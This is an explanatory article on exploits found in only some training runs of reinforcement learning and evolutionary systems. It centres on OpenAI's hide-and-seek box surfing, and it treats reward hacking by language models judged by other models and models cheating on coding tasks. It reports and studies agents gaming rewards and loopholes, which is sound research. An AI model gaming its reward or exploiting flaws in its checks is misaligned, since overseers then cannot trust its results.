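# Exploits found in only some runs of evolutionary and deep reinforcement learning systems

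## What it means for only some runs to find an exploit

In machine learning, an exploit is a behaviour that gains reward or fitness through a bug or loophole that the task's designers did not intend. Researchers classify exploits as specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Exploits occur in both reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, two families of methods that learn by trial and error. Both involve chance, so when researchers train the same system several times under the same settings, one run may produce an agent that uses a scoring bug while the others produce agents that play more or less as intended. A video of the exploit shows only that at least one run found it, so reporting how often this happens requires both the number of runs that found the exploit and the total number of runs.

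### How the two methods learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that rates what happened. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for moving the mug nearer the sink and negative reward for breaking it. An episode is one attempt at the task from beginning to end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. In an Atari game, the return is the score. Deep reinforcement learning stores the agent's behaviour in the parameters of a neural network. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts those parameters so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable. Nobody tells the agent which actions to take or what the reward was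 for. If the robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, pushing things under the table works as well as tidying.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolutionary search needs copying, variation and selection. A program copies a data structure that encodes a candidate solution, changes parts of the copy at random, and lets the fittest candidates produce the next generation. A fitness function, such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls, serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning.

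Evolution strategies (ES) apply the same idea to the parameters of a neural network. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks of about 1.7 million parameters to play Atari games this way. In each round, their program made 798 copies of the current parameter vector, added random noise to each, and played one episode with each copy. It then moved the vector towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

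A run is one complete training or evolution. The agent at the end of a run has a return and a strategy, meaning what it does to earn that return, and the return can be a poor guide to the strategy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Swimmer, a simulated task in which a body should learn to swim. An agent there can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, which is more than the average return of three of the four algorithms compared. Whether a run found an exploit depends on its strategy, so one run can have found an exploit when another with the same return did not.

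### Why the same settings lead to different behaviour

A program's chance events come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. They determine the initial parameters of the network, the noise that varies the candidates, the actions the agent tries and often the state in which an episode begins. Papers often write "three seeds" to mean three runs that differ only by chance. The shorthand is a little misleading, because runs with the same seed can still differ. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study of a method against reward hacking (another name for exploiting the reward), reports that its software libraries can cause such differences.

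Scores can differ widely between runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their evolution strategy three times with the same settings on the Atari game Pong, where 21 is a perfect score and a negative score means the agent lost more points than it won. The finished agents averaged 21, 11.2 and −9.8 points.

Luck matters this much because of the order in which things happen. An agent must first try an action by chance, and only afterwards can reward or selection make the action more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with an equation that biologists already had. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait, and Soubki and colleagues derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be 1 for an action that uses a loophole and 0 for any other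 action. Let $T$ be the share of the agent's actions that use the loophole, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies an action's probability. The share then changes by the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$, which for a trait that an action either has or lacks comes to

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) = T\,(\bar{\omega}_1 - 1),$$

where $\bar{\omega}_1$ is the average factor for loophole actions. If $T$ is zero it stays zero, however large the reward would have been. If $T$ is small, each step adds little, but the growth compounds, so a run in which the loophole comes up a few times early can pull away from a run in which it comes up late. The equation is bookkeeping and does not forecast anything, since $\bar{\omega}_1$ itself depends on which actions the agent happened to try.

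Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how rare the first attempts at an exploit can be. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge that assigned the reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", as correct. At the start, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 loophole patterns under study. At 256 answers per training step, that is about one every 36 steps, and the judge would still have to accept it. Runs from this starting point showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

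The team then used a preliminary round of training to make the model produce the patterns more often, and exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold had the highest "exposure", which is the number of answers per step, times the probability that the starting model produces the pattern, times the probability that the judge accepts it. None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation. A model that already solves most problems earns its reward from correct answers, and an accepted fake answer stands out less from the rest.

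More than chance differed between the 21 runs, because they involved seven judges and the seed number also fixed how densely the team planted each pattern, so 12 of 21 is not the frequency of an exploit. Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment whose runs came closer to differing only by chance. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each question, and rewarded only correct answers. One of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every false suggestion when the suggestion was right half the time, and two of three did when it was right 75% or 90% of the time. Following the suggestion is a shortcut rather than a bug, but the split between runs is the same phenomenon.

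### Frequency, onset and reliability

Reports of exploits often conflate three measures. The frequency of an exploit is the number of runs that found it divided by the number of runs carried out. Its onset is the point in a run at which it first becomes established. The third measure is the share of evaluation episodes (plays by the finished agent, with its parameters fixed) in which the agent uses the exploit. An exploit can be rare by one of these measures and common by another. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested an agent that had found a scoring bug in the Atari game Q*bert, 22 of 30 evaluation episodes ended in a low score. That figure measures the reliability of one trained network, so it can't be used to estimate how many training runs would find the bug.

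When an exploit is said to begin depends on the threshold a researcher chooses. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of language models trained to write code in environments with known loopholes, puts onset at the first training step in which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. Lyu and colleagues required a rise of only five percentage points, sustained over two consecutive evaluations. A run that levels off with a tenth of its answers cheating would therefore count as exploiting under Lyu and colleagues' threshold but not under *SimHack*'s, so the threshold also affects how many runs are reported to find an exploit.

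Even with the line fixed, onset varies between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs for each of eight recipes and repeatedly split each ten into two groups of five. The median onset of one group predicted the median of the other with an average error of 24%. Part of the variation between recipes arises because reward can amplify an action only after the model has tried it. Cheating tended to take over earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem.

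A run that ends without the exploit might have found it later. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents learned to ride boxes over walls only after 380 million episodes. A researcher who stopped at 300 million would not have seen this behaviour. The same problem affects the pilot runs in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and showed no reward hacking with a learned reward signal. The paper acknowledges that longer training might have produced some, and that agents too weak to do anything well also lack the ability to hack the reward.

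Statisticians call such observations censored, because the event had not happened when observation ended. The share of runs that find an exploit is therefore meaningful only alongside the length of those runs. Deng and colleagues record the last step of training as the onset for censored runs. This does little harm when ranking recipes, but it makes a run that never cheated look the same as one that began to cheat at the last step.

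### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose that each of $n$ otherwise identical runs finds an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the rest. All of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each run independently has probability $p = 0.1$ of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one of three runs finds it is 27%. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once needs 29 runs, or 299 if $p = 0.01$.

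To infer $p$ from the number of runs that found an exploit, one can use the exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval. It contains every value of $p$ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. If none of three runs found an exploit, the upper end is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^3 = 0.025$, which is about 0.71.

| Runs carried out | Runs that found the exploit | 95% interval for $p$ |
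|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 to 71% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 to 91% |
| 3 | 2 | 9 to 99% |
| 3 | 3 | 29 to 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 to 31% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 to 12% |

These intervals are too wide to support most casual claims. One success in three runs is consistent with an exploit that appears in one run out of a hundred, and also with one that appears in nine out of ten. In the arithmetic experiment of Soubki and colleagues, the habit appeared in one run of three when 50% of suggestions were right and in two of three when 75% were. That difference of a single run gives almost no reason, on its own, to think that the habit is more frequent at 75%.

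The intervals also assume that the exploit did not affect whether anyone reported the runs. If many laboratories each train three runs of a system with $p = 0.1$, about 27% of them will see the exploit at least once. If only those laboratories publish, the exploit will appear in 37% of the published runs on average, nearly four times the true frequency, even if every laboratory reports its runs accurately.

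### The kinds of evidence

Many well-known exploits come from experiments with only a few runs. Baker and colleagues plotted three runs of hide-and-seek, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three runs per game and algorithm. Readers can estimate an exploit's frequency from three runs, with an interval as wide as those in the table, if the paper reports how many of the runs contained the exploit, which an average curve does not show.

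Anecdotes are more numerous and harder to use. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32. Dharna and colleagues later published 26 from machine learning more widely, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. First-hand accounts are good evidence that an exploit happened and often of how it worked, but they are far from a random sample because they were chosen for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues remark that in ordinary scientific papers "one-off surprises are collapsed into a single data point".

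Answering the question requires counts across many replicates, which biologists have been collecting for longer than machine learning researchers. In an evolution experiment, several replicate populations start from the same ancestor under the same conditions, and researchers can count how many evolve a given innovation. The populations may consist of microbes or self-copying computer programs. An innovation need not be an exploit, but it is likewise a rare event that selection then amplifies, and the number of populations is known from the start. Training experiments with language models have begun to produce comparable data. Deng and colleagues, for example, recorded cheating step by step in 325 runs across 33 recipes.

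Researchers have also measured how much repeated runs of deep reinforcement learning differ. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.0016, which is the probability the test assigns to a difference at least this large if both groups come from the same distribution. However, they measured return, and a difference in return does not show whether any of the ten agents had found a loophole.

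## Box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

In 2019 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. After several hundred million games, the seekers began riding on top of boxes to reach hiders who had walled themselves in. The team called this box surfing. They explained how it works and plotted three training runs, but did not report how many of the three contained it.

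### The game

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 steps and has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. They share a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that agents can push, and randomly generated rooms and walls that they cannot move. The arena runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how bodies move and collide. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 steps, or 40% of the game. During this preparation phase, the hiders can run away or rearrange the arena.

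An agent has three kinds of action. It can apply a force to its own body to move or turn, grab a nearby object so that the object moves with it, and lock an object in place, which prevents the opposing team from moving it.

The reward depends on who can see whom. After the preparation phase, the hiders receive +1 for each step in which all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 for each step in which a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. If the seekers see at least one hider during $v$ of the remaining 144 steps, the returns are

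$$R_{\text{seekers}} = v - (144 - v) = 2v - 144, \qquad R_{\text{hiders}} = 144 - 2v,$$

apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. Hiders who stay out of sight for 108 of the 144 steps thus collect 72 points, and the seekers lose 72. Nobody earns anything for touching a box or climbing a ramp. OpenAI stressed this in its post about the experiment, whose purpose was to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools.

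Baker and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. The agents learned by self-play, so each team faced opponents that were also improving. Each agent acted only on what it could see and remember, but in the main runs all agents shared one set of network parameters. A trick that earned one seeker a reward in one game could therefore change how every seeker played afterwards.

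Training took nearly 500 million games, according to Thor Benson's (2019) article for the news site Inverse. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Benson that the games took five days, with around 4,000 in progress at once.

### The six stages

Baker and colleagues divide training into six stages and name each after its newest strategy. The first five onsets below come from their paper. Where it gives only the interval between two stages, the onset below is the previous onset plus that interval. The sixth comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also puts box surfing slightly later than the paper does, at almost 390 million games.

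| Stage | What the agents learn | Approximate onset (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and climb in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 million |
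| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock the spare boxes before they build the fort | 458 million |

Hiders needed only 10 million games to counter the seekers' use of ramps, perhaps because they already knew how to carry and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. The seekers then needed another 270 million games to find box surfing, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages combined.

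Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence, the fourth strategy, to be the last, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. None of the first four strategies had surprised them, according to Quanta Magazine. Baker told Benson that the team was "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge".

Box surfing depends on ramp defence because surfing has no advantage while seekers can still move the ramps. The boxes are too tall to climb from the floor, so a seeker needs a ramp to get onto one. If that ramp is movable, the seeker can push it to the fort and climb straight in. Riding a box would also work, but it takes more steps and gains nothing extra. In the notation of the Price equation, $\bar{\omega}_1$ for surfing is then close to 1 or below it, so training does not make surfing more common even if a seeker stumbles on it.

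Once the hiders learn ramp defence, a ramp locked at the edge of the arena no longer helps a seeker get over the fort wall, but the seeker can still use it to climb onto a box. The seeker has to bring a box to the ramp, climb the ramp, cross onto the box, grab it and steer it to the fort. It is rewarded only when it sees a hider, so the earlier steps earn nothing by themselves, which may be why the strategy took so long to appear. The strategy also requires an unlocked box, and the hiders had not yet had a reason to lock the boxes they weren't using.

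Some of the hiders' other ways of dealing with ramps would have blocked box surfing. Quanta Magazine shows hiders bringing the ramps inside their fort. Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the game. A seeker cannot get onto a box if every ramp is inside the fort or outside the arena, so seekers would have had little opportunity to learn surfing in a run where the hiders settled on one of these defences.

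Nobody has reported a run that followed this path, but it is a plausible way for chance to lead one run to box surfing and another away from it. Biologists call such dependence on earlier chance events contingency. Here the chance event would occur in the hiders' learning, long before any seeker climbed onto a box.

### How a seeker moves the box it stands on

A person standing on a crate cannot move it steadily across a floor by pushing on it. The crate pushes back with equal force, and if the two stay together the forces cancel. Something outside the pair has to supply the push, as the ground does when someone walks.

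In hide-and-seek, the movement action supplies that outside push. When an agent moves, the simulator applies a force to its body, and no other object receives the opposite force. On the floor, this is a harmless substitute for walking. But Baker and colleagues let the force act whether or not the agent is touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box can still push itself sideways. If it grabs the box beneath it, the box moves with it.

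Let $m$ be the agent's mass, $M$ the mass of the box, $F$ the movement force and $f$ the friction between the box and the floor. Once the agent holds the box, the two move as one body, and while they slide their acceleration $a$ satisfies

$$(m + M)\,a = F - f.$$

For the person on the crate, $F$ would act between two parts of the same system and cancel out, leaving no force to move the crate against friction. In the game, $F$ does not cancel, so the box moves whenever $F$ is large enough to overcome friction.

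Surfing needs both the force and the grab. An agent that pushed itself sideways without holding the box would tend to slide off the top, and one that held the box would stay where it was if the force did not work off the ground. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, which may help explain why the designers did not foresee the combination. A surfing seeker also gains height and, according to Quanta Magazine, can look over walls while it moves.

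### A bug in the physics or a consequence of the rules

Published accounts disagree about what kind of flaw this is. Dharna and colleagues write that the seekers exploited a bug in the physics simulator, but they also quote OpenAI, which attributes box surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the way an agent's actions become forces. They insert "in MuJoCo" in square brackets into the quotation, which makes the mechanism sound like part of the physics engine.

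OpenAI encouraged the same reading when it announced the work, tweeting that the agents ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics" (reproduced in The Sociable). A TechCrunch account on the World Economic Forum's website (2019) instead calls box surfing "an unintended feature of the game world".

The mechanism supports TechCrunch's description. MuJoCo correctly calculated how two joined bodies move under an outside force, and the experimenters had set it to apply that force. Baker and colleagues cite box surfing as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design" of the environment, and mention inaccuracies in the physics simulation separately.

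Pushing ramps through walls is a better example of a physics bug than box surfing. A solid ramp should not pass through a solid wall under any rule of the game, and OpenAI attributes this to the hiders abusing MuJoCo's contact physics, the part of the engine that handles collisions. A more accurate engine would prevent this but not box surfing. To prevent surfing, a designer would have to change the actions, for example by switching off the movement force when an agent leaves the ground. Anyone who rebuilds the game in a different engine with the same action rules will also reproduce the surfing loophole.

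Box surfing is an exploit, but it is less clearly a case of specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues divide such behaviour into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, as when a boat-racing agent circles a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment permits something it should not. They put hide-and-seek in the second group, and seekers on boxes do find the hiders, as the reward was meant to encourage.

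Whether surfing defeats the purpose of the task therefore depends on how one defines that purpose. Dharna and colleagues think the designers wanted strategies that people might use, without exploiting flaws in the physics. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did," and the team's paper counts it as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated tool use. This attitude may have affected what the team recorded. Researchers studying a bug would have a reason to ask how many runs contained it, but Baker and colleagues were mainly interested in how far the sequence of strategies went.

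### What the plots can reveal

The reward curve is a poor guide to whether box surfing has emerged, because both teams are learning. If the seekers see a hider during 72 of the 144 steps, both teams have a return of zero. If the seekers then learn a new way into forts while the hiders learn to build better ones, both returns can stay at zero even though every agent plays differently. Baker and colleagues warn in a footnote that agents can discover a new skill without a change in reward.

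OpenAI's post adds that rating systems such as Elo, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, can show that agents have improved against older opponents but can't distinguish a new strategy from a refinement of an old one.

The team therefore also measured the greatest movement of any box and of any ramp, and counted how many of each were locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. Several stages should be recognisable in these data. As hiders learn to build forts, they move boxes farther and lock more of them during the preparation phase. When seekers start using ramps, the ramps should move more after the preparation phase, and ramp defence should raise the number of ramps locked before the seekers are released.

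Box surfing is harder to recognise. It moves boxes after the preparation phase, but agents have been moving boxes since stage two, and the measure does not distinguish a box that a hider drags from one that a seeker rides. OpenAI acknowledges in the post that the absolute distance an object moves is ambiguous, because it doesn't show the direction of movement.

Surf defence is easier to detect because the hiders begin to lock boxes they are not using. A late rise in the number of locked boxes is therefore indirect evidence that the seekers had been surfing earlier. It is not conclusive, because the hiders might lock spare boxes for another reason, such as to stop seekers from moving them.

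A program could measure box surfing directly by counting the games in which a seeker stands on an unlocked box while grabbing it and travels with it for more than some minimum distance. The simulator already calculates the positions this requires. With this count for each run, a researcher could choose a threshold, such as 5% of games, and determine whether and when the run found the exploit.

### How many runs found it

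Baker and colleagues plotted the mean of three runs for both the rewards and the object statistics, and drew each run as a dotted line. In the text they give one onset per stage, but they do not say how many runs reached box surfing or surf defence, or when each run did so. They also do not say whether 380 million is an average over the runs, the onset in one run, or a value read from the mean curve.

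The distinction matters because the mean can look similar for different sets of runs. Suppose a measure jumps from 0 to 1 in each run when surfing begins. If three runs start surfing at 330, 380 and 430 million episodes, the mean climbs in three steps and passes one half at 380 million. If two runs start at 380 million and the third never does, the mean also passes one half at 380 million, but it stops at two thirds. Real curves are noisier, and the measures that Baker and colleagues plotted do not isolate surfing. The dotted lines show the runs separately, but a reader would still have to infer box surfing from patterns in object movement and locking.

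OpenAI's post does not settle the question either. It describes "a series of six distinct strategies and counterstrategies" in one sentence and refers to "as many as six distinct strategies" emerging in another. The second phrase could mean that some runs stopped earlier or, equally, that all runs passed through six strategies in turn. The press described the experiment as a single sequence of events, with one date for each discovery.

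Some evidence suggests that box surfing occurred in more than one run. Baker and colleagues report that all six stages, including box surfing, also appeared when each agent had its own parameters and in several variants of the environment. Those runs used different setups from the three plotted runs, so they cannot be combined with them to estimate how often box surfing appears.

At least one of three otherwise identical runs found box surfing, but the exact number is unknown. Even if all three found it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that find it would start at 29%, which is too low to establish that most runs do. There is also no basis for saying that box surfing appeared in a minority of runs.

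OpenAI did use the word "rare" about a different exploit. Early versions of the arena had no outer boundary, and hiders learned to grab a wall or a box and run away with it indefinitely. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's descriptions, says this happened "in rare cases" when agents received no penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues, describing the same behaviour, write that the hiders "would always win". Both statements could be true if hiders learned the trick in only a few runs but used it constantly in those runs. "Cases" might also refer to individual games. Neither account includes a count, so they don't show how often the exploit occurred.

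### Why the timing matters

Onsets for each run would also show what kind of process produced box surfing, and two simple models make very different predictions. In one, the seekers are waiting for a lucky event that has the same small chance of happening in every game after ramp defence. Waiting times then follow an exponential distribution. The published figures put the wait at about 270 million games, and a run of 500 million games leaves about 390 million after ramp defence. If 270 million were the true average wait, the probability that a run would end without box surfing would be

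$$e^{-390/270} \approx 0.24.$$

About a quarter of runs would miss it, and the chance that all three runs found it would be about 45%.

In the other model, seekers occasionally take a short ride early on, and training slowly makes the whole chain of actions more probable. With 4,000 games running at once, luck would largely average out, so the runs would begin to surf at similar times, nearly all before 500 million games. A single published onset of 380 million games fits both models. Three separate onsets would give at least a first indication of which model is right, because under the exponential model the standard deviation of the waiting time equals its mean.

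A run can also miss box surfing because it never reaches ramp defence, as happened in some of OpenAI's tests with smaller training batches. Suppose eight of ten runs reach ramp defence, and seekers learn to surf in four of those. Surfing then appears in 40% of all runs, but in 50% of the runs in which the hiders created the conditions for it. A low frequency could therefore mean that either surfing or the stages before it are hard to discover.

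Surf defence also makes it harder to count the runs in which surfing appears. Once the hiders lock all the spare boxes, surfing stops working. According to the published figures, this happens about 70 to 80 million games after surfing begins. A researcher who watched only the finished agents might therefore see no surfing in a run where it had appeared earlier. A reliable count would need measurements made throughout training, or copies of the agents saved along the way.

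Repeating the experiment takes a lot of computing time. At five days a run, thirty consecutive runs on the original hardware would take five months. OpenAI published code for the environments, and in May 2024 a user asked on the code's issue list whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training. The question is still open, and the list contains no counts of runs or records of when box surfing began.

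## Hide-and-seek under changed settings and in later reimplementations

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in simpler arenas, with smaller batches of experience and with less information, and in many of these experiments the agents never reached box surfing. Other teams have since rebuilt the game with different agents and software. Almost none of this work reports the number of runs, so it is often unclear whether a change of setting or chance determined how far the agents got.

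### Arenas with less randomness

In the main setting, the number of agents, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls changed from game to game. Baker and colleagues removed this variety step by step, kept the batch size the same, and recorded how many of the six stages appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
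| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2* |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2* |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The asterisks mark settings in which the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. The last setting has the same stage count but no asterisk, so its hiders presumably built ordinary forts instead.

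The evidence that walls matter is fairly good. Three pairs of settings differ only in whether the arena had walls, and in each pair the agents with walls got further. If walls made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to come out either way, and all three would favour walls with probability $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$. A plausible explanation is that forts are harder to build in an open arena, where hiders can't use an existing wall as one side, and seekers have little use for a ramp until there are forts to climb into.

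The evidence on team size is much weaker. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages and single-agent teams reached two, but with walls, team size made no difference. Team size may matter only in the open, where a lone hider has to fetch every side of the fort. But even if it never mattered, and every run in an open arena had an even chance of getting past stage two, comparing one run of each would still put the larger teams ahead one time in four.

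More runs per setting would settle this, but Baker and colleagues give one stage count for each setting and don't report the number of runs behind it. The table's first row is the main setting, for which they plotted three runs. Its "6" could mean that all three runs reached surf defence, or that the best one did. If the counts record the furthest stage that any run reached, settings with more runs were more likely to get a high count. If each run had a 50% chance of success, three runs would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

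The length of training in each setting is also missing, so a low stage count could come from a run that ended early.

The table raises the minimum number of runs with box surfing to four, out of an unknown total. Agents learned it in the main setting, in the two other settings with walls, and in the experiment where each agent had its own parameters.

### Variants that ended at ramp defence

Baker and colleagues also used a simpler arena, the quadrant, with a single room in one corner. Two boxes start inside the room, and agents can lock boxes but not ramps. The four-stage progression includes hiders blocking the doors with the boxes, seekers learning to climb in with the ramp, and hiders responding by pulling the ramp inside before they close the doors.

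A seeker outside the room then has no ramp to climb and no box to ride. The same situation might arise by chance in the main arena if hiders took the ramps into their fort, but here the rules lead to it. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), a study of faster training methods, uses a quadrant with one box and one ramp, and its game also has four stages.

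A version of the main game in which hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden also had four stages. In a further variant, eaten food reappeared elsewhere in a central square, so hiders needed a fort around the whole square. They learned to build one after about 15 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. If these figures are typical of more than one run, a modest change in the arena can triple the experience needed to learn a strategy or prevent the strategy from appearing.

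### Batch size and the value function

Each update to the agents' network uses a batch of recent experience. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million games and 34 hours. The intervals between stages given elsewhere in the paper add up to about 110 million games before ramp defence. Baker and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from different runs or from a different criterion for when a stage begins.

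With batches of 32,000 chunks, the agents needed roughly as many games to reach ramp defence as with the default batch size. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, they did not reach it. The paper says these experiments never converged, but OpenAI's post says only that they failed "in the allotted number of episodes", and neither gives that number. These results are censored observations, because the agents might have reached ramp defence with more episodes.

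Luck is a less likely explanation here, because both failures occurred at the smallest batch sizes. Smaller batches also make updates noisier. The noise in an average falls with the square root of the sample size, so if the chunks were independent, an update from 8,000 of them would be $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as noisy as one from 64,000. That much noise can easily hide the small advantage of a strategy that agents have just begun to try.

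The other large effect came from restricting the input to the value function, a second network that predicts an agent's return during training. PPO makes an action more probable if the result is better than this prediction. In the main runs, the value function received the full state of the arena, including objects the agent could not see. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to the agent's own view, with the same computing budget, the agents never got past stage three, ramp use.

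The paper refers to "the experiment" in the singular, which suggests one run. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such runs that would reach stage four within the budget is 0 to 97.5%. The restriction probably slows learning, since the network predicts less accurately without relevant information, but one failure can't show by how much.

Other design choices, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, drastically increased the training the agents needed. After a change like that, a run can end before the agents learn box surfing, even though it is still possible.

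### Other unintended behaviours

In another exploit besides box surfing, hiders in early versions of the arena ran away indefinitely. Neither OpenAI nor Dharna and colleagues report how often this happened. In the final arena, agents receive a reward of −10 for going outside a square with 18-metre sides, compared with +1 for a step of successful hiding.

That penalty closed the loophole, so the published runs of the final game cannot show how often agents would have found it. Only runs of the early builds could show that, and Baker and colleagues do not report how many of those they made. They also do not report how often hiders pushed ramps through walls.

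A separate game about protecting food also produced a surprise. Three hiders had to keep two seekers away from 50 food pellets scattered across the middle of a walled arena. Seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Seekers could not move for the first 100 of 200 steps, and hiders could not move for the last 60.

During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and trapped them there with long boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. The rules stopped the seekers from acting but did not stop other agents from moving them. As with box surfing, the agents achieved the stated goal through a combination of rules that the designers had not thought through.

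The trap appeared in every version of the game tested. It emerged after 35 billion samples when hiders faced no penalty for going near the walls, 70 billion when the penalty began after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. Each version needed at least one run, so hiders must have found the trap in at least three runs. This suggests that agents find the loophole fairly reliably, although the number of runs per version is again not reported.

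### Later reimplementations

A strict replication would use the original arena, agents and training settings, continue for at least 458 million games, and report the stages reached in each run. The closest attempt is *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced software for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processor cores. Yi Wu co-wrote both this paper and the OpenAI paper. The team used the same environment configuration, network design and PPO settings as Baker and colleagues, and their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster, measured in hours of training.

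Mei and colleagues were testing the speed of their software and used ramp defence as the end point. They describe the original result as having four stages and do not mention box surfing. They averaged their Atari and football results over five seeds, but give no number of runs for hide-and-seek. In the original experiment, box surfing began after 380 million games, nearly three times as many as the default agents needed for ramp defence. If Mei and colleagues ended their runs soon after ramp defence appeared, they had little chance of seeing box surfing.

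*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) changes much of OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. Its agents are drones that can fly over walls, so the arena has no ramps. Hiders learn to block windows and doorways and receive a reward for each opening they close. Hiders and seekers train separately and with different algorithms, whereas in OpenAI's experiment both teams learned together.

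Kamal and colleagues trained hiders for 3.3 million steps both with and without a curriculum of increasingly difficult arenas. Only the hiders trained with the curriculum learned to build shelters. The team does not mention any repeats, so the difference could be due to chance. They report running, chasing and fort building, and count ramp use as "satisfied" because the drones learned to fly in through windows. They do not mention box surfing, which would be pointless for an agent that can fly.

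Kamal and colleagues also write that their agents built shelters 22.7 million steps earlier than OpenAI's, but this figure comes from subtracting 2.3 million steps from 25 million games. At 240 steps per game, OpenAI's figure is 6 billion steps. The comparison would mean little even in the same units, because Kamal and colleagues rewarded shelter building directly. Their agents found loopholes of their own. Seekers passed through walls after hitting them at high speed, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the penalty for collisions. The paper doesn't give a count for either loophole.

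Hide-and-seek has also been a candidate for much faster simulation. Madrona, a game engine for training agents, runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. Shacklett reports in *Madrona v0.1* that a colleague's training runs on the cooking game Overcooked fell from over an hour to under a minute. The post has no hide-and-seek results, so it gives no evidence on whether box surfing appears in a Madrona version. A similar speedup for hide-and-seek would make it practical to do dozens of training runs and count how many produce box surfing.

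The most recent attempt, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), replaces the learning method altogether. It has OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained model, play a version with one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the arena, then the seeker takes over. Both see only images of the scene and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviews what happened and adds lessons to a written playbook it can use in the next round.

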